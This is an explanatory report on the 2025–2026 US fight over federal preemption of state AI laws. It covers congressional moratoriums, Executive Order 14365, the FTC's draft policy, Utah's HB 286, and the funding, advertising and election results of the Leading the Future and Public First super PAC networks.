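| Forecast of AI's effect on the economy | Goldman Sachs: growth 0.4 points a year higher | Penn Wharton: GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
| Extra tax revenue | Up to $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total over ten years | Up to $269 billion | $600 billion |

The smaller part of the November estimate covers contracts. The government spends around $1.3 trillion a decade on consultants, accountants and other professional services. Wagener assumed that national rules would raise AI adoption in these firms by 20%, multiplied that by a 15% productivity gain, and got 3%, or $39 billion. He gave no source for the 20%. The multiplication is correct only if the 20% means 20 more workers in every hundred. If half the workers already used AI, a 20% increase would add ten in every hundred and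 save about half as much.

The tax revenue, which makes up 94% of the total, has a bigger problem. Wagener took the Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year, applied the usual federal tax share of 17.3% to each year's gain, and credited all the resulting revenue to preemption. His table compares a baseline economy with one that has "Federal Preemption of State AI Regs", and the difference is the whole effect of AI. This implies that without preemption AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years. Penn Wharton published its forecast in September 2025, when states were free to regulate AI and Congress had just refused to stop them.

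If preemption accounted for a tenth of AI's effect, the extra tax revenue would be $56 billion and the total, taking the contract savings as given, $95 billion. Nobody knows the right fraction. State rules might slow adoption somewhat, and Wagener gives sensible reasons why (delayed launches, smaller markets and higher insurance costs), but he did not measure any of them. His estimate was still useful in Washington, where Congress was considering preemption for the second time when S&P Global (2025) reported it as what a ten-year pause would save.

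### Two defeats in Congress

The first attempt was the ten-year moratorium of 2025. Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, got it through his committee in May as part of the budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then introduced a nearly identical version in the Senate, without the House's exemption for criminal laws, according to the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank.

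This kind of budget bill can pass the Senate by a simple majority, but its provisions have to be about the budget. Cruz's first text mentioned BEAD broadband money, but the ban would have bound every state whether or not it took any. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, he tied enforcement more closely to the broadband funds. The Center for American Progress said the new text still amounted to a blanket ban and probably put the full $42.5 billion at risk, not just the $500 million the bill was adding. Americans for Tax Reform praised the same drafting as "threading the budgetary needle".

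The two sides also disagreed about what the ban would cover. The Alliance for the Future had told senators that laws applying to every technology would survive. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a memo opposing a ten-year ban, warned that the ban's loose wording could block lawsuits for fraud, wrongful death and wrongly denied insurance whenever an AI system was involved. Courts might have read the ban more narrowly, but a state would have had to risk its broadband money to test that.

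The decisive split was among Republicans. On June 27, 17 Republican governors wrote to the party's leaders in Congress, John Thune and Mike Johnson, to oppose the measure. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee also helped to stop it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin overstates how many senators disliked the idea, because supporters have little reason to go on record for a measure that is sure to lose. But the governors had shown that a Republican senator who voted for preemption would be voting against Republicans at home.

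That autumn, Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed a second attempt at a moratorium, through either the annual defence bill or an executive order, S&P Global reported. CCIA timed the release of its $600 billion estimate to coincide with the push, and Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, ran advertisements supporting a national standard. In the last week of November, 300 state policymakers and 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium. By December 3, Republicans had dropped it from the defence bill.

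While that attempt was still under way, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that a new moratorium would probably have to come with some substantive federal AI policy to have a realistic chance. Later events bore this out. The states' defenders had been able to say that Congress was offering nothing in exchange, and supporters of preemption needed an answer.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump did not wait for one. On December 11, 2025, he signed the order published as Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he gave these instructions:

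- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days and make those states ineligible for BEAD money meant for purposes other than building networks.
- Every agency was to consider limiting its discretionary grants to states that had no such law, or that agreed not to enforce it while the grant lasted.
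- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers were to draft legislation for Congress.

One of those two was David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture. Trump also told officials to consult Sacks at nearly every other step.

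None of this cancelled a state law. The task force can only sue, and judges decide the cases. The broadband condition applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", a significant qualification given that Congress had twice declined to enact a ban. The instruction on discretionary grants could matter more, because it covers every agency and a state may depend on many such programmes. Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, said the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). He was right about the law, but a legislature worried about lawsuits and losing grants might still give way.

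Trump promised exceptions for child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI, but he applied them only to the legislation his advisers were to write, so the task force could still challenge a child safety law.

### The White House framework and the family groups

Outside groups soon asked Congress for the statute that Trump's order could not supply. Americans for Prosperity and its allies did so in their January 2026 letter. On March 20 the White House published its own four-page proposal, with 27 recommendations by Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Sacks's term as special adviser ended days later, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026).

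The White House wanted to keep states out of three areas, which CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* lists:

- how companies develop AI;
- the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it;
- developers' liability when other people use their models to break the law.

The last two restate a principle from the Alliance for the Future's manifesto, that the law should punish the criminal and not restrict the tool. The first would cover SB 53 and similar laws. States would keep their general laws and their protections for children.

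In return, the White House offered very little on frontier risk. It recommended that the relevant agencies understand the national security concerns and plan for them. CSET inferred that the administration would prefer Congress to bar the states from regulating development and not regulate it either. That would fit the critics' description of federal AI law as close to zero. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". CCIA's Schruers welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk may invite legal challenge", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

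Conservatives were as divided as they had been the summer before. Two days before the framework appeared, Blackburn had released a rival draft, the TRUMP AI AMERICA Act. It would have preempted state laws only where they conflicted with it, ended Section 230 protection for online platforms and imposed a duty of care on AI developers. Industry was likely to fight the last two provisions fiercely.

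Within days, conservative family groups launched a coalition called the Alliance for a Better Future, easily confused with the similarly named nonprofit on the other side. Its members include the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, accused technology companies of seeking "regulatory and legal amnesty" while "eliminating state protections", according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*. The coalition planned to spend at least $10 million on lobbying and advertising in 2026.

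These groups are difficult for the opponents to dismiss. Critics of AI safety advocacy usually point to effective altruist donors, and organisations that campaign against pornography don't fit that description. They care most about issues affecting children and families, which the White House had already offered to leave to the states. The offer did not win them over because they also objected to the companies writing the federal rules.

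### The FTC's theory and Colorado's law

The FTC was supposed to produce its policy statement by March 2026. On July 1 it voted 2 to 0 to ask for comments on a draft, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The commission relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. It reasoned that AI companies lead customers to expect the most accurate answer their systems can give, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal deceives its customers. If a state law forces a company to do that, the commission argued, the company cannot obey both state and federal law, and the state law is "impliedly preempted".

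The FTC's example was Colorado, which in 2024 had passed the first broad American law on discrimination by AI systems. The law required companies to guard against outputs that could disadvantage protected groups, even where the harm came from a customer's foreseeable use. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relied mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

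Colorado had weakened its law before the FTC published its draft. The lawsuits probably helped, though nobody can say what the legislature would have done without them. The FTC kept Colorado as its example, arguing that an AI company might still be liable for discrimination by its customers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

The theory has a gap because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid deception by telling users clearly what its system aims to do. A company could therefore follow Colorado's law, tell users that it does, and obey both governments. Arnold & Porter, a law firm, made a similar point about state laws on transparency and discrimination. It added that the FTC could fall back on the looser test and argue that such laws are an obstacle because they push companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. TechFreedom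 (2026), a technology policy group, had written in March that the text of Section 5 preempts no state law.

The objections came from an unusually wide range of groups. The attorneys general wrote that only Congress or the courts can declare a state law preempted, and that most people expect the products they buy to comply with the law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) imagined the same policy applied to newspapers, with a federal agency deciding whether an editor had put ideology ahead of accuracy. R Street agreed with the FTC that the patchwork of state laws is a problem but opposed the proposal because the government would be policing AI output. If even supporters of preemption reject the method, a court may well reject it too. The proposal was not final when comments closed on July 31, and the FTC had not said when it would finalize it,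 according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*.

The theory would also do little against disclosure laws such as SB 53, which does not require a developer to change its model's answers.

### Utah's HB 286

The clearest case of federal pressure on a safety bill comes from Utah, a state that Republicans control. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House who had worked in sales at Google, introduced HB 286 in 2026. The bill applied to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and those earning at least $500 million a year had the heaviest duties. They would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers could have sued. A company would also have needed a child protection plan if its chatbot had a million monthly users and children could foreseeably use it.

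A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it.

The letter had no legal force. It seems to have worked because Republican senators did not want to defy a Republican president. The change after an undisputed committee vote is hard to explain otherwise, although bills also die for reasons that never become public. The word "unfixable" is also revealing. Trump had promised to leave child protection to the states, but the White House did not suggest that Utah keep that part of the bill and drop the frontier duties.

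Industry had less success in Connecticut, which has a Democratic governor. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill there, SB 5, at a hearing in March and in May asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, but he signed it.

On June 23, Fiefia won the Republican primary against a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, with 69.5% of the vote. The result shows that a Republican could oppose the White House on AI and still win easily among his party's voters. It doesn't prove that Utah Republicans wanted an AI safety law, because many things affect a state primary. A week before the primary, Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers, from 42 states in all, had signed a letter against a three-year freeze on state AI laws in a House draft.

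Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia told the December panel he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety for the states. This is closer to the White House's position than his record suggests, since much of HB 286 dealt with frontier developers. He objects that Congress has not acted. Neither he nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law in the next twelve months, and Fiefia planned to bring his bill back in the coming session.

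## Who funds and runs Leading the Future?

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate voted down the moratorium on state AI laws, some of the industry's richest investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and an allied nonprofit. It supports candidates who want a single national policy on AI and opposes those who want stricter rules. Nearly all the money it has disclosed came from the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna.

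Leading the Future announced a budget of $100 million and said it would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Its press release promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with the people who support them (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*). Andreessen Horowitz had supported the failed moratorium.

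### The parts of the network

The main committee, also called Leading the Future, collects the large donations. It passes money to other committees that buy election ads and buys none itself.

| Part | Type | What it does | Spent for or against candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Super PAC | Collects and distributes money | Nothing directly |
| Think Big | Super PAC | Supports and opposes Democrats | $18.5 million |
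| American Mission | Super PAC | Supports Republicans | $16.3 million |
| Building the Future | Super PAC | Supports candidates who favour data centres | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Runs ads about AI policy | Not public |

The spending figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tally of election filings, as of late November 2026. The main committee also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state politics.

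Splitting the network by party lets it influence Congress whichever party is in control. It also separates the network's advertising, so Republicans see ads from American Mission and Democrats see ads from Think Big, although the same donors pay for both.

Building the Future did not begin running ads until mid-October. It spent all of its $2.5 million on one Republican, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. On December 1, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still listed no donors for it. According to Akin's *Compliance Reminder* (2026), post-election reports were due on December 3, a month after the vote.

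### How a donor's dollar moves

On August 22, 2025, a16z gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main committee. On December 15, Leading the Future gave $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Think Big then bought ads and reported each purchase with the candidate's name. Voters can look up Think Big's donors, find Leading the Future at the top, and then look up Leading the Future's donors. They can't tell which donor's money paid for a particular ad, because Leading the Future pools its donations.

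It is harder to find out who receives the money, although super PACs must disclose whom they pay. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint the watchdog group filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on May 5, accusing Think Big and American Mission of paying through shell companies. Each had sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total that year, to two corporations in Delaware, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Both corporations registered on the same day in 2025 and gave mail centres as their official locations. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis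 by The Intercept.

Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* argues that two new and unknown companies could hardly provide such a wide range of campaign services themselves, so they must be paying established firms to do it. Federal law forbids a committee to use a shell company to hide those firms. The suspicion is reasonable, but it is still an allegation, because outsiders cannot see whether the Delaware companies do any real work.

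By May 2026, the FEC had gone more than a year without the four commissioners it needs to open a formal investigation or impose a penalty, according to the news site NOTUS.

The largest gap in the public record is who funds Build American AI. A nonprofit of this kind can run an ad that names a candidate and criticises his record on AI. According to NOTUS, as long as the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file an annual tax return that gives the total it raised.

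Leading the Future's filings show that it gave the nonprofit Build American AI $500,000 in 2025 and nothing in the first quarter of 2026, when all $13 million it passed on went to election committees. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that Build American AI would spend an eight-figure sum, at least $10 million, on advertising by the spring of 2026. If it did, almost all the money came from donors the public cannot identify. They may be the same people who fund the super PACs, but nobody outside the network can check.

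### The donors

Six donors account for all the outside money in the super PACs' filings:

| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| a16z | Leading the Future | $25 million in August 2025 and $25 million in February 2026 |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million |
| Ron Conway, an investor | Think Big | $500,000 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises, the company of the investor Joe Lonsdale | American Mission | $250,000 |
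| Perplexity, an AI search company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |

Leading the Future has received $75.85 million, 99% of it from a16z and the Brockmans. News reports sometimes name Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as donors alongside their firm. The 2025 filing records a single payment from the firm and credits half to each founder, so adding all three amounts counts the money twice.

Judging by these figures, Leading the Future looks more like the project of one investment firm and one couple than the voice of a broad industry, as it presents itself. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI itself are not on the list. Other companies may have given to Build American AI.

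### Why the totals disagree

Press reports have put the network's fundraising at $100 million, $125 million and $140 million. These figures came from the network itself and are much higher than what its super PACs reported.

| Date | Total the network announced | Outside money in the super PACs' filings |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | $100 million | No filing yet |
| End of 2025 | $125 million | $50.85 million |
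| April 2026 | More than $140 million | $75.85 million, to the end of March |

Money held by the nonprofit explains part of the gap. The network said it began 2026 with $70 million in cash. Its three super PACs held about $50 million at that point, so the remaining $20 million or so was presumably in Build American AI or in state committees.

Pledges probably explain much of the rest. The network's total rose by about $15 million between the two later announcements, but Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reported that the main committee alone received $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. The total should have risen by at least that much, unless the network had already counted some of the money as pledges in 2025. The network had also told reporters to expect a second $25 million from the Brockmans, which never came.

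The inflated figures spread widely. Even the Campaign Legal Center repeated, in its complaint against the network's committees, that they had raised over $125 million.

By late November 2026, the Leading the Future network had spent $37.3 million for or against candidates in 50 races, less than a third of the total it had announced for 2025. Its largest expense was $8.2 million to oppose Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who wrote the state's RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In late October, days before the election, the network still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny.

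### Moffatt, Vlasto and Targeted Victory

Two political consultants run the network, one from each party. Zac Moffatt was digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and co-founded Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee. Josh Vlasto worked for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that a16z helps to fund.

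Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found former Targeted Victory staff throughout the campaign against AI laws:

- Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, was the firm's vice president of public affairs.
- Jill Barclay, the nonprofit's president in its legal filings, was a managing director.
- Josh Arnold, another former executive, joined a16z as a registered lobbyist on AI.

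Barclay had also been treasurer of a group that funded attacks on politicians sceptical of cryptocurrency. In 2022, Targeted Victory ran a campaign for Meta that, according to the Washington Post, aimed to turn the public against TikTok.

These connections explain how the network could start so quickly, with people who knew each other and had done similar work for the cryptocurrency industry. They are weaker evidence that Targeted Victory profits from the network. In 2025 the main committee spent about $539,000 on running costs, and none of the payments it itemised went to the firm. The largest share, about $386,000, went to Prusik Partners, a consultancy in Henderson, Nevada, where the committee also has its address. Targeted Victory might have worked on the ads as a subcontractor, but the payments through Delaware make that impossible to check.

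### The Fairshake model

Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional elections. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, they spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million helping defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who led the banking committee and was sceptical of cryptocurrency. Fairshake backed the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000.

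*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as building a huge fund and using it to punish the industry's opponents and help its friends in both parties. Even before any money is spent, a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill has to consider that it might bring millions of dollars of attack ads at the next election. Most will never face those ads, but some may decide that the bill is not worth the risk. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model".

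The announced totals matter because a pledge can deter a legislator as effectively as money already received, if the legislator believes it. The network therefore gained from publicising the largest total it could defend, and had little reason to explain how much of the money it had received.

Candidate questionnaires are another part of the model. Stand With Crypto, run by a Targeted Victory vice president, graded politicians on their support for cryptocurrency. Build American AI has sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy, and Transformer suggested that the group might publish similar grades. Donors can use the answers to decide whom to support, and candidates who respond commit themselves early, often before they have studied the subject or heard from the other side.

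AI is a harder subject for this approach than cryptocurrency. Few voters had strong views on how to regulate digital coins, so Fairshake could attack a sceptic without starting an argument about the coins. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival network Public First, told NOTUS that AI is a general-purpose technology "that everyone has a view on". Carson has an interest in saying so, but he is supported by a Pew survey, cited by the Los Angeles Times, in which 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

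Unlike Fairshake, Leading the Future also faced an opponent with comparable money from its own industry, because Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm in early 2026.

### What the ads talk about

Like Fairshake, Leading the Future planned to advertise on whatever voters in a district cared about, even if that meant never mentioning AI. In Texas, American Mission spent nearly $750,000 on ads that called Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer and Trump ally, a "MAGA warrior" who would lower everyday costs. Gober's own website, by contrast, listed American dominance in AI among his priorities.

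In New York, Think Big attacked Alex Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that has contracts with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It urged Democrats to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores called the claims false and said he had left Palantir because of its work for ICE. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir and supports the administration's border policy, donates to the network, though his company's money went to the Republican committee. In Texas, by contrast, the network's other arm urged Republicans to elect a candidate it called a MAGA warrior.

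Moffatt and Vlasto openly told reporters their real objection to Bores, accusing him of "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back AI jobs and innovation across the country. Bores thought this openness helped him because he could tell voters that the AI industry feared him. But people who saw only the ads would not have learned that the dispute was about AI.

Many interest groups advertise this way, and it is legal. But the network would be misleading people if it said its victories show public support for its policy, since voters who chose a candidate because of immigration or prices have not endorsed a national AI framework.

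Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, does talk about AI. At its launch, Moffatt and Vlasto promised to promote the "opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and to challenge "misinformation" from ideological groups. The nonprofit defends the technology, while the super PACs work to defeat the technology's critics on other grounds.

Leading the Future has softened how it describes its aims. In August 2025 it stressed innovation, China and the "vast force" trying to slow AI down. By April 2026 its leaders said they wanted a national framework that creates jobs and "protects the safety of users, families, and communities". In September Moffatt spoke of "responsible policies", according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The Alliance for the Future softened its language in much the same way. Leading the Future's leaders did not say in any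 of these statements what the framework would require of frontier model developers. NOTUS bluntly calls the phrase "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing AI laws, and blocking state laws is the only part of the framework the network has made clear.

### Trump's allies, the Democrats and Meta

Leading the Future worked with both parties and spent $10.3 million supporting Democrats, which made it an imperfect ally for President Trump, who wanted Republicans to keep Congress. Some of Trump's allies, including David Sacks, backed a separate 501(c)(4), Innovation Council Action. The group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose. A Fox News headline about a new pro-AI group, backed by Trump allies and planning to spend $100 million on the midterms, probably refers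 to Innovation Council Action.

The network's spending was more Republican than its two-party structure suggests. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $8.2 million, all of its attack money, opposing a Democrat. Trump had also endorsed many of these Republicans, including the Senate candidates Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Common Dreams reported a New York Times finding that the major AI super PACs had spent more on supporting Democrats, but that count appears to include Public First's committees.

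The network's relations with Democrats became much worse during 2026. In April, several advocacy organisations urged a group of Democrats to refuse its support. In September, more than 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter asking party leaders to do the same. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said progressives had worked to make the network "as toxic as AIPAC", the pro-Israel lobby. Candidates cannot turn the money down, because a super PAC spends it independently, but they can denounce the spending. If enough of them do, the network's help becomes a liability.

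Meta kept its political money separate from Leading the Future's. It announced $20 million for a super PAC in California and $45 million for another committee, the American Technology Excellence Project, both for state elections. These are planned amounts, so they are not comparable with those in Leading the Future's filings. The focus on states makes sense because Meta faces rules on children's safety and social media as well as AI, and states have been more active than Congress on all three. Because Meta controls its own committees, it also doesn't have to agree on targets with a16z or OpenAI's president. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft used ordinary corporate PACs, which give limited sums to candidates in both parties.

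### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February it told the New York Times that the second half would arrive by the end of March. On September 30 the Times reported that the second half was not coming.

Brockman had decided months earlier not to make the second donation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes a message he sent to OpenAI staff in June, in which he wrote that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". He and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He did not announce this publicly, so for more than three months outsiders had reason to think that the network could still expect the money.

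OpenAI employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block AI regulation. In May, Brockman told an interviewer that he did not agree with all of the network's spending decisions. Ten days before his message, OpenAI published a statement that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". The company also said that Brockman had acted in a personal capacity, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026).

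The gift was legally personal, because the filing lists the couple and not the company. But Brockman is OpenAI's president and co-founder, and he was paying to shape rules that OpenAI would have to follow. His message shows that staff found it hard to separate the gift from the company.

In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC. The PAC claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind. The employees' donations came after his message, so they can't have caused the decision, but the earlier criticism may well have. Brockman said the problem was the distraction to staff, and did not say that he had changed his views on regulation.

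After the Brockmans withheld funds, a16z was the source of about two-thirds of the money in the super PACs' filings. The network still ended October with more cash than the Brockmans had withheld, so it was not short of money.

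## Did the election spending work?

Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in 2026 won, but many were running in safe seats, so there is little evidence that its money was the reason. Alex Bores, the one candidate it opposed, lost, but he was an underdog before the network bought its first ad, and other groups with AI money spent more than twice as much to help him.

### Public First and the Guardrails Alliance

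Public First is the main rival network. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, had founded it by the time the first ads ran in December 2025, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Its structure resembles Leading the Future's. A nonprofit, Public First Action, raises most of the money and passes some of it to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both.

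According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the network wants transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and it opposes the preemption of state laws. Carson is more flexible about preemption. In an article that the Office of Rep. Lieu republished, he called it "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington can agree on a comprehensive law.

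Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic stipulated that the group could not spend Anthropic's money on elections, Sledge reported. That condition matters less than it seems to, because if Anthropic's gift pays for salaries, lobbying and policy ads, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates.

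Most of those other donors are anonymous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own, but the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) found that millions more came from people whose names are not public. Voters can trace nearly all the money in Leading the Future's super PACs to a16z and the Brockmans, but they can't do that for Public First's super PACs, which rely mainly on the nonprofit.

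The Guardrails Alliance is a much smaller group on the left. Democratic organisers led by Shaunna Thomas launched it in June 2026 with support from technology workers, and it campaigns for workers' rights as well as AI safety rules. It reported nearly $400,000 in cash that summer, when Leading the Future had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

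### Why did Leading the Future choose Alex Bores?

Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's transparency law for frontier developers. He had pushed for a stronger version, but Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting duties and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the final law but continued to oppose Bores, according to the article from the Office of Rep. Lieu.

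Bores was running for the Manhattan seat of Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who was retiring after more than 30 years in the House. The district is so Democratic that the June primary would effectively choose its next representative. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* compares the campaign against him to Fairshake's against Senator Sherrod Brown. Brown was a much more impressive target because he had been a senator for 18 years, while Bores was a state assemblyman in a crowded field.

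The first television ad against Bores was about AI. Leading the Future accused him of giving "dysfunctional bureaucrats" power over the technology, which would "crush innovation" and "cost New York jobs". It also claimed that groups funded by "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" were backing him. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the second claim inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had supported effective altruist groups before his arrest, but that does not make Bankman-Fried the source of the donations to Bores.

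The network's better-known ads, about Bores's work at Palantir and immigration enforcement, were probably a better fit for a Democratic primary, where few voters were likely to resent rules for AI companies. The network also attacked him for accepting help from rival super PACs, though much of that help was a response to its own attacks.

| Who spent | For or against | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against Bores | $8.2 million |
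| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

Press reports give different totals for the race because they count different groups. Sledge's $21.3 million covers the two main networks, while Transformer's total of more than $27 million also includes the two smaller groups that supported Bores. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit says Public First alone spent $15 million on him, roughly $2 million more than its super PAC reported. The nonprofit may have spent the difference.

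### Why did Bores lose?

On June 23, 2026, Lasher, another state assemblyman, won the primary with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came a distant third.

The simplest explanation for Bores's four-point loss is that the attack ads worked. $8 million of advertising could account for a gap that small. But Lasher also had strong advantages. He was Nadler's protégé and Hochul's former director of policy, and both endorsed him. Bloomberg also spent more to help him than Leading the Future spent to hurt Bores.

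Some of Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He said the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin's side lost the race, so he had a reason to describe the attacks as a failure.

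There is some evidence for his view. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% in November 2025, when Leading the Future entered the race, to 31% the day before the vote. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead.

Lasher's odds, however, rose over the same months from 61% to 68%. Both men gained as the other candidates faded, so the market does not show that Bores was taking support from Lasher. Much of the money for Bores arrived late in the campaign, around when the polls narrowed. He may have gained from the publicity, from $19 million of friendly advertising or from voters abandoning weaker candidates, and these figures cannot separate those causes.

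Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto issued a general statement about a national framework, which Calvin took as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the result. The network may also have wanted to stay on good terms with Lasher.

Leading the Future stopped one supporter of AI regulation from reaching Congress, but another, Lasher, won the nomination. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the "two big AI companies" interested in the race that he "won't be taking my cues from either of you".

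Public First did no better. Adam Kovacevich of the industry group Chamber of Progress said Public First had wanted to be able to claim that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

### The November results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates, and 41 of them (85%) won seats in Congress, according to the Bloomberg story in NDTV Profit. Public First backed 17, and 10 of them (59%) won.

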